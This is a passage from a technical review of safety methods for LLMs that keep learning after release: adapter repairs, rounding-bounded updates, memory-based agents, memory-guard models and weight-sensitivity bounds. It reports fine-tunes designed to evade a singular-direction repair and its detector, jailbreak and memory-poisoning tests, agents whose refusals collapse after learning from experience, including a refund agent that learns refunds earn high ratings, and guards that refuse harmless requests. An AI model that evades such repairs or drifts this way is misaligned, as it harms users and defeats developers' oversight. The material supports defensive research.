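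These results differ on which rank is worst, and none supports treating a lower rank as safer. A developer who changes the rank to save memory should repeat the safety tests at the new rank.

### Restricting the direction of an update

Safe LoRA tries to keep an adapter's update in line with earlier safety training. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, give the formulas. For each layer, the method takes the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base version, and builds a matrix $C$ from it:

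$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{V V^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. It then measures how much multiplying the update $\Delta W$ by $C$ changes its direction:

$$\rho = \cos(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W).$$

If $\rho$ is below a chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. The method needs no training data and runs after fine-tuning.

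The score does not depend on whether an update strengthens alignment or undoes it. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, called its singular directions, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1 and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the piece. For example, reversing the direction of the largest piece of $V$ gives the update $\Delta W = -u_1 v_1^\top$. Multiplying this update by $C$ only rescales it by the positive factor $\sigma_1^2 / \|V\|_F$, so it gets the best possible score, $\rho = 1$, even though it reverses part of the largest change that alignment training made. The method restricts updates to the directions in which alignment training changed the weights, and moving back toward the unaligned model uses those same directions.

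SafeMERGE uses the same score but a different remedy. The developer first trains a second adapter on harmful prompts paired with safe replies. Where a layer's $\rho$ falls below the threshold $\tau$, the method blends the task update $\Delta W_f$ with the safe one, $\Delta W_s$:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s.$$

The best thresholds were typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned several models on school mathematics and measured the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe:

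| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe replies | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics accuracy | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B, unsafe replies | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics accuracy | 58.4% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

With SafeMERGE, both models gave fewer unsafe replies than they had before fine-tuning, so some of its advantage must come from the extra safety training in the second adapter, not from finding the damaged layers. The fine-tuning data was harmless, so the table shows protection against side effects but gives little evidence about deliberate attacks.

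Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing which layers to merge by the Euclidean distance the update had moved them, instead of by $\rho$. On Llama-3.1-8B, this left 17.4% of replies unsafe and cut mathematics accuracy to 42.1%. The size of a weight change was a poor sign of damage because large changes were often useful.

SaLoRA constrains the update during training. Kim and colleagues group it with methods that project low-rank updates into a null space computed from recorded activations, so that the updates have little effect on the model's hidden states on safety prompts. This protection depends on how well those prompts represent the harmful requests the model later receives.

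Published results don't show whether Safe LoRA or SaLoRA works better. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note that the two original evaluations used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs (passes through the data), harmful questions and judge models. Judge models can also be wrong. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama-Guard classified many of those answers as unsafe. When they fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and recovered later, so short nightly updates may stop when safety is at its worst.

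Two further results are evidence against restricting only the direction of an update. Lee and colleagues compared a projection in the style of Safe LoRA with shrinking the whole update to the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B, the projection restored refusal better than shrinking did after ordinary harmful fine-tuning. It did no better than shrinking when the attacker had designed the update to survive repair. When Drake and Eberstadt steered full fine-tuning on bad medical advice away from the misalignment direction, the share of misaligned replies rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise it. A similar restriction reduced misalignment on insecure code, so whether it helps depends on the data.

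### Removing the largest singular directions

Lee and colleagues tested a repair that decomposes the update into its singular directions, removes the two with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$, and keeps the rest. They reasoned that a short harmful fine-tune concentrates its effect in a few strong directions. The repair doesn't require a pair of aligned and unaligned models.

On four checkpoints, after short fine-tunes of the attention matrices, removing the two largest directions of the weight update returned the refusal rate to between 0.76 and 1.00 wherever harmful training had removed refusal. Removing two random directions never raised the rate above 0.26, but this control is weaker than it looks because two random directions hold much less of the update than the two largest.

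How well the repair worked depended on the training settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs of training on the attention matrices. Two changes that were not meant to defeat the repair made it less effective. It restored 74% when the adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three.

A deliberate attempt succeeded completely. Lee and colleagues added a training penalty on the share of each update's squared size held by its largest direction,

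$$\lambda \sum_{\text{matrices}} \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

which spread the harm over many directions. The two largest then held about 15% of the update's squared size, compared with 60% in an ordinary harmful fine-tune. After the repair, the model still refused nothing, and Llama-Guard classified 94% to 98% of its replies as unsafe.

The spread update was also much smaller, averaging about 0.23 per adapted matrix, compared with about 0.61 for the ordinary harmful fine-tune. Both updates reduced refusal to almost zero. A cap on update size between those two figures would have blocked the ordinary fine-tune but allowed the deliberately spread one.

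The developer also can't count on being warned when the repair fails. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the singular values of 75 harmless adapters. It flagged every update that used the spreading penalty but only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair had failed, because most of the failures came from ordinary fine-tunes whose singular values looked normal.

### Learning inside the rounding interval

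In-cell learning, the method by which Liu and colleagues keep each 4-bit weight inside its rounding interval, builds the limit into a formula. The served model uses a full-precision value for weight $i$:

$$w_i = \hat w_i + M_i \tanh\!\big(s\,(BA^\top)_i\big),$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the released value, $M_i$ is no more than the distance from $\hat w_i$ to the nearer edge of its interval, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are low-rank, as in LoRA. The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between $-1$ and $1$. If $\hat w_i = 0.10$ and $M_i = 0.02$, the weight stays between 0.08 and 0.12 whatever values training gives $A$ and $B$. Re-quantizing, which means rounding the weights to 4 bits again with the released scales, therefore returns the released file.

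In exact arithmetic, the formula guarantees that every weight stays within its interval. In the two long runs where one weight left its interval, training had pushed many weights almost to the edge, where rounding the stored numbers can move a weight outside. Clipping weights back into their intervals after unrestricted training also guarantees that the saved weights are within bounds, but the served model then differs from the one that was trained, and clipping did not repair the run that had already diverged.

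After updates with this method, published releases of Qwen3 and Gemma recalled 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that the facts were absent from the models, but they did not run this check on the three largest releases. The updated models could also combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that no single training sentence answered.

Learning tasks in sequence caused heavy forgetting. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task. Replaying examples from earlier tasks during each update raised this to 84.8%. In a larger test with 3,000 facts, a model trained on all of them in one run recalled 61.2%, while a model trained through six updates with replay recalled 31.0%.

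The intervals also fill up. Liu and colleagues estimate that a small model's lifetime capacity is about 2.3 to 3.4 times what its first update can absorb. The developer can make room by consolidating, which means rounding the updated weights to new codes and releasing a new file. An 8B model that was consolidated after every second task and trained with replay throughout kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned in each earlier task. It still became worse at learning new material, and its recall of newly taught facts fell from 0.761 in the first task to 0.376 in the last.

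General capability fell too. Over the full cycle, scores on three reasoning benchmarks dropped by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The score on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, dropped by 13.7 points. The model had already lost 8.2 of those points after the first task, when it had not yet been consolidated and re-quantizing still returned the released file exactly.

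The restriction did help behavior somewhat. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary adapter updates with the same updates clipped to the intervals. In all sixteen converged runs that recorded both, clipping reduced the damage to text prediction on subjects other than the one trained on. This is an observed tendency, and the validation of the release still does not apply to the served model. Liu and colleagues add that the intervals are not specific to facts, so a change in behavior could also fit within them.

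### File, rollback and behavior

A developer needs separate evidence that the released file is intact, that updates can be undone, and that the model behaves safely. The developer can prove that the file is intact by comparing its codes with those of the original. In-cell learning passes this test between consolidations, and so does a LoRA adapter that is never merged. The file would still pass if the adapter had made the model stop refusing harmful requests.

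To roll back a model, the developer needs the earlier weights or every update made since, and must return any memory the system has since changed to its earlier state. After consolidation, dropping the latest update returns the model to the consolidated file, so the developer can recover the original release only if they kept a copy.

A claim about behavior needs either tests of the updated model or a proof that connects changes in weights to changes in replies. In-cell learning gives such a proof a starting point, since the intervals bound the total movement of the weights at

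$$\|w - \hat w\| \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i M_i^2}$$

before training begins. The rank of a LoRA adapter gives no such number, because $B$ and $A$ can grow without limit.

Rollback also doesn't limit harm that nobody has noticed. In the earlier example, where an update raises the nightly assistant's harmful-output rate a hundredfold, detaching the adapter would stop the harm at once, but the developer would have no reason to detach it until a test or a complaint exposed the problem. If that took a month, the assistant would have given about 3,000 harmful replies by then.

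## Confining updates to memory

A developer can also leave every weight as released, add no adapter, and let the system learn only by writing records to a store that it searches later. Besides notes and past cases, the records may be rules distilled from those cases, or skills, meaning procedures that the system can run again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the reply to a request $x$ as

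$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)]),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $M$ for the store and $M(x)$ for the records that the system retrieves for this request. The brackets mean that the records join the request in the prompt. Whatever the system has learned reaches its reply through $M(x)$.

### One cycle, with a limit at each step

The cycle starts when the agent acts. A customer-service agent, for instance, might answer a complaint and call its refund tool. Qi and colleagues place permission gates and sandboxes at this stage. A gate enforced by ordinary code works regardless of what the agent has read. For example, a refund tool that rejects any amount above the price paid limits the loss on each order, even if every record in the agent's memory is wrong.

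The system then evaluates the episode, using a customer's rating, an automatic test or the agent's own critique. The developer can limit which signals count. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that local success is evidence that an update is useful, but does not authorize its wider reuse. A high rating after a refund shows that the customer was pleased, but not that the refund was due.

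After an episode, the agent writes a condensed record of it to the store. The developer can limit who may trigger a write, cap the length of a record, and choose between free text and fixed fields. According to *SAGE* (2026), existing systems decide what to store either by fixed rules, such as adding everything, or by using a language model to judge each fact. SAGE first estimates whether a fact is new enough to justify editing the memory.

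During consolidation, the system merges, summarizes and discards records. *CraniMem* (2026) describes a design with two stores of limited size, which moves useful episodes into the long-term store and drops the rest. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that repeated summarizing can gradually distort facts. They also propose an expiry rule that scores each record by

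$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved the record successfully, $\eta$ sets how quickly records fade and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. The system removes or archives a record when its score falls below a threshold. With $\eta$ at 30 days, $\kappa = 1$ and a threshold of 0.1, an unused record lasts 69 days. But each successful retrieval restarts the clock, so a harmful lesson that the agent uses every week never expires. A firm limit has to count from the date of writing.

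Finally, when the agent retrieves records for a new request, the developer can limit how many reach the prompt and what they may influence. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", the permission for it to influence a later decision. For example, a record of a past refund might shape the wording of a reply, while the decision to pay depends only on the order database.

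### Why frozen weights do not fix behavior

Suppose the refund agent is a tiny model that grants an undeserved refund with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-4 + 2k)}},$$

where $k$ is the number of retrieved records in which a refund earned a high rating. With no such record, $p$ is 1.8%. With three, it is 88%. The model's two weights are $-4$ and $2$ throughout, so the parameter change $\|w_t - w_0\|$ is exactly zero. The chain of proofs from a weight limit to a harm limit breaks at its first arrow because that arrow assumes that both versions of the model read the same input.

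In a real language model, the effect of context can even be written as a change of weights. Let $a$ be the vector that reaches a weight matrix $W$ when the model reads the request alone, and $a'$ the vector when it also reads the records. Then

$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

as multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms. *Learning without training* (2025) derives this kind of rank-1 update for a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, and shows that it is the smallest matrix that has the effect. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block, with a more realistic architecture. No stored weight changes, and the equivalent update differs from token to token. Its size depends on how far the records move the hidden state, which a limit on their number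 or length does not control.

When the system retrieves nothing from memory, the prompt is the same as the reference model's, and so is the distribution of replies. Weight updates don't have this property. If a share $q$ of requests retrieves any record, the harmful-output rate can therefore rise by at most $q$. For the nightly assistant, even $q = 1\%$ would allow about 10,000 harmful replies a day in the worst case, compared with one from the reference model. A more useful rule withholds records from every request that a filter flags as sensitive. The assistant then answers those requests as the reference model would, and the remaining risk lies in the requests the filter misses.

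### Drift from harmless experience

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models whose memory held experience from benign tasks only. The agents collected this experience on ordinary tasks, either browsing the web or acting as a simulated home assistant, and then faced harmful tasks in the same setting. The attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks on which the agent misbehaved, rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14.0 percentage points.

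A longer prompt might have caused this whatever it contained. To check, they removed the records and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, one of the web benchmarks, after online learning:

| Model | Before learning | With retrieved records | Same length, no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
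| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the records accounts for nearly all of the increase here. The household results are less clear, because lengthening the instructions moved the rate by up to 3.3 points in either direction, and the records raised Qwen3-235B's rate by only 2.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drift to the content of the records, which come from completed tasks and contain examples of how to proceed but almost never of when to stop. They read the cases in which retrieval had turned a safe response unsafe, and most involved such action patterns. In the household tests, however, 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, came from records that had mainly repaired the format of the agent's output. Those agents had looked safe before learning partly because they were failing at the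 task, so some of the measured loss of safety reflects their becoming more competent.

Retrieving more records at once made GPT-4o less safe on the other web benchmark, although each record was harmless. This is direct evidence for limiting how many records reach the prompt. The drift persisted through runs of more than 800 steps. Adding records of refused harmful tasks reduced the drift, but the agent then completed fewer benign tasks.

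In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat memories only as references and to decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and lowered the attack success rate to 13.1%.

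They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. By contrast, models in the same paper that trained on their own data lost safety gradually. One simulated run with ten test queries can't show how common such sudden losses are, but it shows that staying safe through past updates is weak evidence that a model will stay safe after the next one.

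*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests models whose memory is already flawed. Removing that memory substantially lowered the attack success rate. Models with a more elaborate memory system remained susceptible to contaminated records and biased user feedback.

### Membrane, a memory that may only block

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses stored experience to improve safety. It adds a guard, a separate model that reads each request and either passes it to the protected model or refuses it. The guard consults stored records, each of which pairs the conditions for blocking a type of attack with those for allowing a similar harmless request. For example, a record about weapons requests disguised as research also states that a question about defensive safety protocols should pass. After each interaction, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete a record. Ordinary code then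 rejects any write that breaks the format, nearly duplicates another record or exceeds the 200-record limit. The guard normally sees at most five records per request.

Using memory records only to decide whether the guard refuses a request gives a bound that the other designs lack. The protected model never reads the records, so whatever they contain, the guarded system can't answer more harmful requests than the protected model would alone. If the developer takes the unguarded model as the reference, its harmful-output rate is an upper limit for every later version. If the assessed system already included the guard, a degraded memory could still raise the rate to the unguarded level. The bound doesn't limit how many harmless requests the guard may refuse.

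Choi and colleagues tested whether the guard could learn a new attack while in use. They paired six published jailbreak methods (ways of wording a request to get around refusal) with two benchmarks, HarmBench for chat requests and AgentHarm for agent tasks, to make 12 streams. For each stream, they prepared the memory on the other five methods, then sent requests using the sixth, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. The guard decided on each request before learning from it. They compared this guard with the same guard with its memory frozen, scoring both by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests allowed.

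Learning raised F1 by more than the statistical uncertainty on 11 of the 12 streams. False refusals also rose on 11 of the 12. These five streams show the range, with each cell going from the frozen guard to the learning one:

| Stream | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, iterative refinement | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 88.5 → 88.9 |
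| HarmBench, flipped text | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 89.7 → 97.2 |
| HarmBench, persuasion | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% | 69.0 → 82.4 |
| AgentHarm, nested scenarios | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% | 78.9 → 92.3 |
| AgentHarm, persuasion | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% | 41.0 → 73.2 |

Choi and colleagues argue that F1 already accounts for the extra refusals, and that a guard with little preparation was moving toward the balance that a fully prepared one reaches. But F1 gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, and real traffic contains unequal numbers of them. If the nightly assistant received 100 persuasion attacks among its million daily requests, and the last row of the table applied, then with learning it would stop about 39 more attacks a day but refuse about 119,000 more harmless requests. AgentHarm's harmless tasks are counterparts of harmful ones, so learning would probably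 add fewer refusals in ordinary traffic, but they could still outweigh the benefit.

The test also supplied a harmless counterpart for every harmful request, whereas a deployed guard would have to find these counterparts itself. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired learning in a separate test with frozen memory, false refusals on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 26.2%.

Planting false records hardly changed how many harmful requests got through, but in the worst case it raised false refusals from 10.8% to 32.1%. Giving unvetted records less weight in retrieval brought both rates back to about their original levels.

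### Reading, tracing and deleting what the system has learned

A Membrane record is a short, human-readable text. If each record also includes a reference to the interaction it came from, a developer who finds a bad reply can look up which records were in the prompt, trace them to their source, and delete them. The deletion takes effect at the next retrieval, without retraining. An adapter offers no comparable way to remove one lesson after later updates have built on it. Labeling sources also lets developers cap each contributor's share of the store.

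It is less clear whether memory also leads to better behavior than training on the same data. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned two guards with LoRA on the same interactions Membrane had learned from, in two training settings. They tested these guards and Membrane on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B guard refused 26.9% or 52.5% of these prompts, depending on the setting, compared with 9.1% for Membrane, which runs on the same model. But a fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3 refused only 4.4% in the better setting, and it also blocked more plainly harmful prompts than Membrane did, 92.9% against 89.7%.

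Deleting a record can also leave its effects behind. Once the refund agent has stored the lesson that refunds earn good ratings, it grants more refunds, collects more high ratings and writes more records like the first. Deleting the first record leaves the others in place, and a summary that drew on it may still contain the lesson. Chen and colleagues found that the research they reviewed concentrates on admitting records, retrieving them and containing them locally. They found little evidence on repairing the later records that a bad one led to, or on testing again after learning resumes.

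Many systems don't keep the information that such a repair would need. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that several systems "forget" a record by making it harder to access, so it may still be in the store. Many also do not log who authorized the forgetting or how to reverse it. To make deletion reliable, a developer would have to store with each record the identifiers of every record that was in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Deleting a record could then flag every record derived from it for review.

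## How much the output can change when the weights change

Some limits, such as the rounding intervals of in-cell learning, fix how far the weights may move. To work out how far the replies can move as a result, a developer needs a sensitivity bound, an upper limit on how far a network's output can move when its weights move by a given amount. In its plainest form the bound is

$$\|f_{w+u}(x) - f_w(x)\| \le K\,\|u\|,$$

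where $w$ stands for the reference weights, $u$ for the change, $f$ for the network's output on an input $x$, and $K$ for a number that the developer computes in advance. Mathematicians call the smallest $K$ that works everywhere the Lipschitz constant. With a known $K$, keeping the weights within $r = \varepsilon/K$ of the reference would keep the outputs within $\varepsilon$, which is the first arrow in the chain from weights to harm.

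### Adding up the error layer by layer

The derivation is easiest for a network of $L$ layers in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_i$ and every layer except the last then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score for each possible answer.

The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|W\|_2$, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector:

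$$\|W\|_2 = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|}.$$

It equals the largest singular value. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has a spectral norm of 2.

Suppose an update turns each $W_i$ into $W_i + U_i$, and the input has length at most $B$. Let $f^i$ be the reference network's output after layer $i$, and let $E_i$ be the distance between that output and the updated network's output after the same layer.

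1. Bound the signal. ReLU never lengthens a vector, so $\|f^i\| \le B\,\|W_1\|_2 \cdots \|W_i\|_2$.
2. Follow the error through one more layer. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart either, so the next layer stretches the existing error by at most $\|W_{i+1}\|_2 + \|U_{i+1}\|_2$. The change in that layer's own weights adds new error in proportion to the signal:
$$E_{i+1} \le \big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2 + \|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\,E_i + \|U_{i+1}\|_2\,\|f^i\|.$$
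3. Repeat this from the input, where $E_0 = 0$, up to the last layer. If every $\|U_i\|_2$ is at most $\|W_i\|_2 / L$, the extra stretching by the changed weights multiplies the total by at most $(1 + 1/L)^L$, which is always less than $e \approx 2.718$.

The result is the perturbation lemma of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*:

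$$\|f_{w+u}(x) - f_w(x)\| \le e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

They used it to estimate how well a network's accuracy on its training data carries over to new data. It is useful for limiting updates because every quantity on the right except the input length $B$ can be computed from the weights.

### Why depth ruins the bound

If inputs have length at most 1 and every layer changes by 1%, the lemma limits the output change to $e \times 2^3 \times 0.03 \approx 0.65$ for three layers of spectral norm 2. For 32 such layers, the limit is $e \times 2^{32} \times 0.32$, or about 3.7 billion. Each extra layer adds 0.01 to the sum of the relative changes and doubles the product of the norms.

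The lemma is somewhat loose because of the factor $e$. Solving the recursion in step 2 exactly gives a smaller limit, which a network with a single neuron per layer can reach:

| Layers | Spectral norm of each layer | Limit from the lemma | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 2 | 3.7 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The growth does occur in some networks. If each of 32 neurons in a chain doubles its input, an input of 1 produces about 4.3 billion, and raising every weight by 1% increases that to 5.9 billion. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the exponential growth disappears when the spectral norms are close to 1, as in the last row. In practice these norms are rarely below 1, according to *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019).

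For other networks the bound is far too large. Consider 32 layers of two neurons each. Odd layers double the first number and halve the second, and even layers do the reverse. Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the lemma again gives 3.7 billion. But the two layers in each pair cancel out, so the network returns any input without negative entries unchanged. Applying the recursion to pairs of layers instead of single layers shows that, for an input of length 1, changing every layer by 1% moves the output by at most about 2.5.

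The lemma's limit of 3.7 billion holds for both networks but doesn't distinguish between them. If the best answer leads the runner-up by 5 points, a limit of 0.65 guarantees that the best answer stays the same. A limit of 3.7 billion allows any answer the network could give, so a developer can't use it to certify anything.

Finding exactly how much the output can change takes a lot of computation. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that computing a network's exact sensitivity to its input is NP-hard even without attention, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the network grows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the corresponding question for weights that may vary within set ranges, and shows by reduction from a known hard problem that it is also hard in the worst case.

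### What transformers add

A transformer has a residual path around each block, which adds the block's output to the hidden state $x$ to give $x + \text{block}(x)$. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that this sum can change by twice as much as $x$ does, even if the block never amplifies a change. In a model with 32 layers of two blocks each, these doublings could multiply to a factor of $2^{64}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

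Normalization rescales each hidden vector to a standard size. This helps with step 1 of the derivation because it stops the signal from growing, but it hurts step 2 because it greatly enlarges any vector close to zero, along with any error in it.

Attention is the hardest part to bound. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from the whole text, and the weights in that average depend on the vectors themselves. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that the standard form has no global Lipschitz constant. When one token's vector is zero, it attends equally to all the others. If it moves slightly, its attention shifts at a rate that grows with the spread of the other vectors, which has no upper limit.

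There is a limit on how much the output can change if inputs have bounded size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, since a model has a finite set of possible inputs. The limit may still be large, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

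These are bounds on sensitivity to inputs, but they matter for weights too, since changing an early layer changes the input of every later one. The direct dependence on weights also gives large numbers. For an attention layer with $H$ heads (parallel attention operations) and hidden vectors of $N$ numbers, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) derives the factor

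$$3HA^3BN^3$$

between the largest change in any weight and the largest change in the output, where the input entries are at most $A$ in size and the weights at most $B$. With 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and $A = B = 1$, the factor for one layer is about 6.6 trillion.

Newhouse and colleagues tried to train transformers with a small built-in bound on input sensitivity. They replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, rescaled attention, removed normalization and capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

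Over 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case the bound allows. The measurement can't guarantee this in general, because it covers only one batch of text and one set of weights.

### Why distance between weights misleads

A large change in the weights can leave the output the same. Since $\text{ReLU}(1000z) = 1000\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, a developer can multiply one layer by 1,000 and the next by 1/1,000 without changing any output. For two neurons in a row with weights 1 and 1, the new weights are 1,000 and 0.001, a distance of about 999 from the old ones.

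A LoRA adapter's factors can change without changing the model's output. Multiplying $B$ by 1,000 and dividing $A$ by 1,000 leaves their product $BA$ unchanged. A limit on an adapter should therefore apply to $BA$, the change it makes to the model's weights, rather than to $A$ and $B$ separately.

A tiny move can also change the answer, if it points the right way. Suppose that $z$ is the vector entering the last layer, and that the top answer $t$ leads the runner-up $p$ by a margin of $\gamma$ points. The change

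$$\Delta W = -\frac{\gamma}{2\|z\|^2}\,(e_t - e_p)\,z^\top$$

closes the gap exactly, where $e_t$ and $e_p$ are vectors with a 1 in the position of the answer and 0 elsewhere. Its size is $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|)$. If $z$ has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, then $\|z\| = 64$, and a change of size 0.022 is enough to close a margin of 2 points. Spread over the 8,192 weights involved, that is about 0.0002 per weight. A change of the same size built from a vector perpendicular to $z$ would have no effect at all on this input.

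### Bounds that ignore rescaling

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, show that rescaling can make bounds based on ordinary weight distance arbitrarily pessimistic. They measure change along paths instead. A path is a route from one input through the network to one output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. If $\Phi(w)$ is the list of all path values, their bound for two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$ is

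$$\|f_w(x) - f_{w'}(x)\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\,\|\Phi(w) - \Phi(w')\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $x$ in absolute value. In the example above, the path value is $1 \times 1$ before rescaling and $1{,}000 \times 0.001$ after it, so the bound is zero, as it should be.

The path bound also works for the two-neuron network whose layers cancel out. Only two of its paths have nonzero values, both equal to 1. If an update raises every weight by 1%, each value becomes $1.01^{32} \approx 1.37$. The bound is then 0.75 for inputs with entries up to 1, which is exactly how far the output moves for the input (1, 1). For the chain of 32 doubling neurons, the path bound is still 1.6 billion, because that network's output really can change that much.

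The theorem applies only if no weight changes sign between $w$ and $w'$. Gonon and colleagues show that the theorem does not hold without this condition, but if all the weights in $w$ are nonzero, a small enough step satisfies it. The theorem covers skip connections and pooling but not attention, so it does not apply to a whole language model.

The path metric is also hard to compute, because a network has too many paths to list. When an update only shrinks weights, as pruning does by setting some to zero, the metric equals the difference between two totals, each of which takes one pass through the network. Online learning makes some weights larger and others smaller, and the difference can then be less than the true metric, so a safety limit that relied on it could allow updates it should block. Gonon and colleagues also give an upper bound that holds for any update, but it grows with the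 network's width and depth.

### From a margin to an allowed step

The margin $\gamma$ turns a sensitivity bound into a limit on the update. The lead of one answer over another is a difference between two scores, so it can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance that the whole vector of scores moves. An update that changes the answer must therefore satisfy

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,K\,\|u\|,$$

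as Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove for networks of any architecture that has such a $K$. Any update smaller than $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}K)$ leaves the answer as it was.

For a margin of 1 point and inputs of length 1, the perturbation lemma, used in place of $K\|u\|$, allows every layer of the three-layer network to change by about 1.1%. It allows every layer of the 32-layer network to change by about two parts in a trillion. That is far less than the change from rounding a weight to an ordinary 32-bit number, which can be six parts in a hundred million.

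Evans and Tanner compared this kind of limit with measured changes. They set a growing share of the weights to zero in ResNet18, an image classifier that they had trained to change some answers once pruned. On one image, the original margin was 2.55 points. They estimated $K$ at about 564 from the network's gradients at its current weights:

| Weights set to zero | Size of the change | Largest loss of margin predicted | Measured loss of margin |
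|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 0.00 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.32 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | 5.38 |

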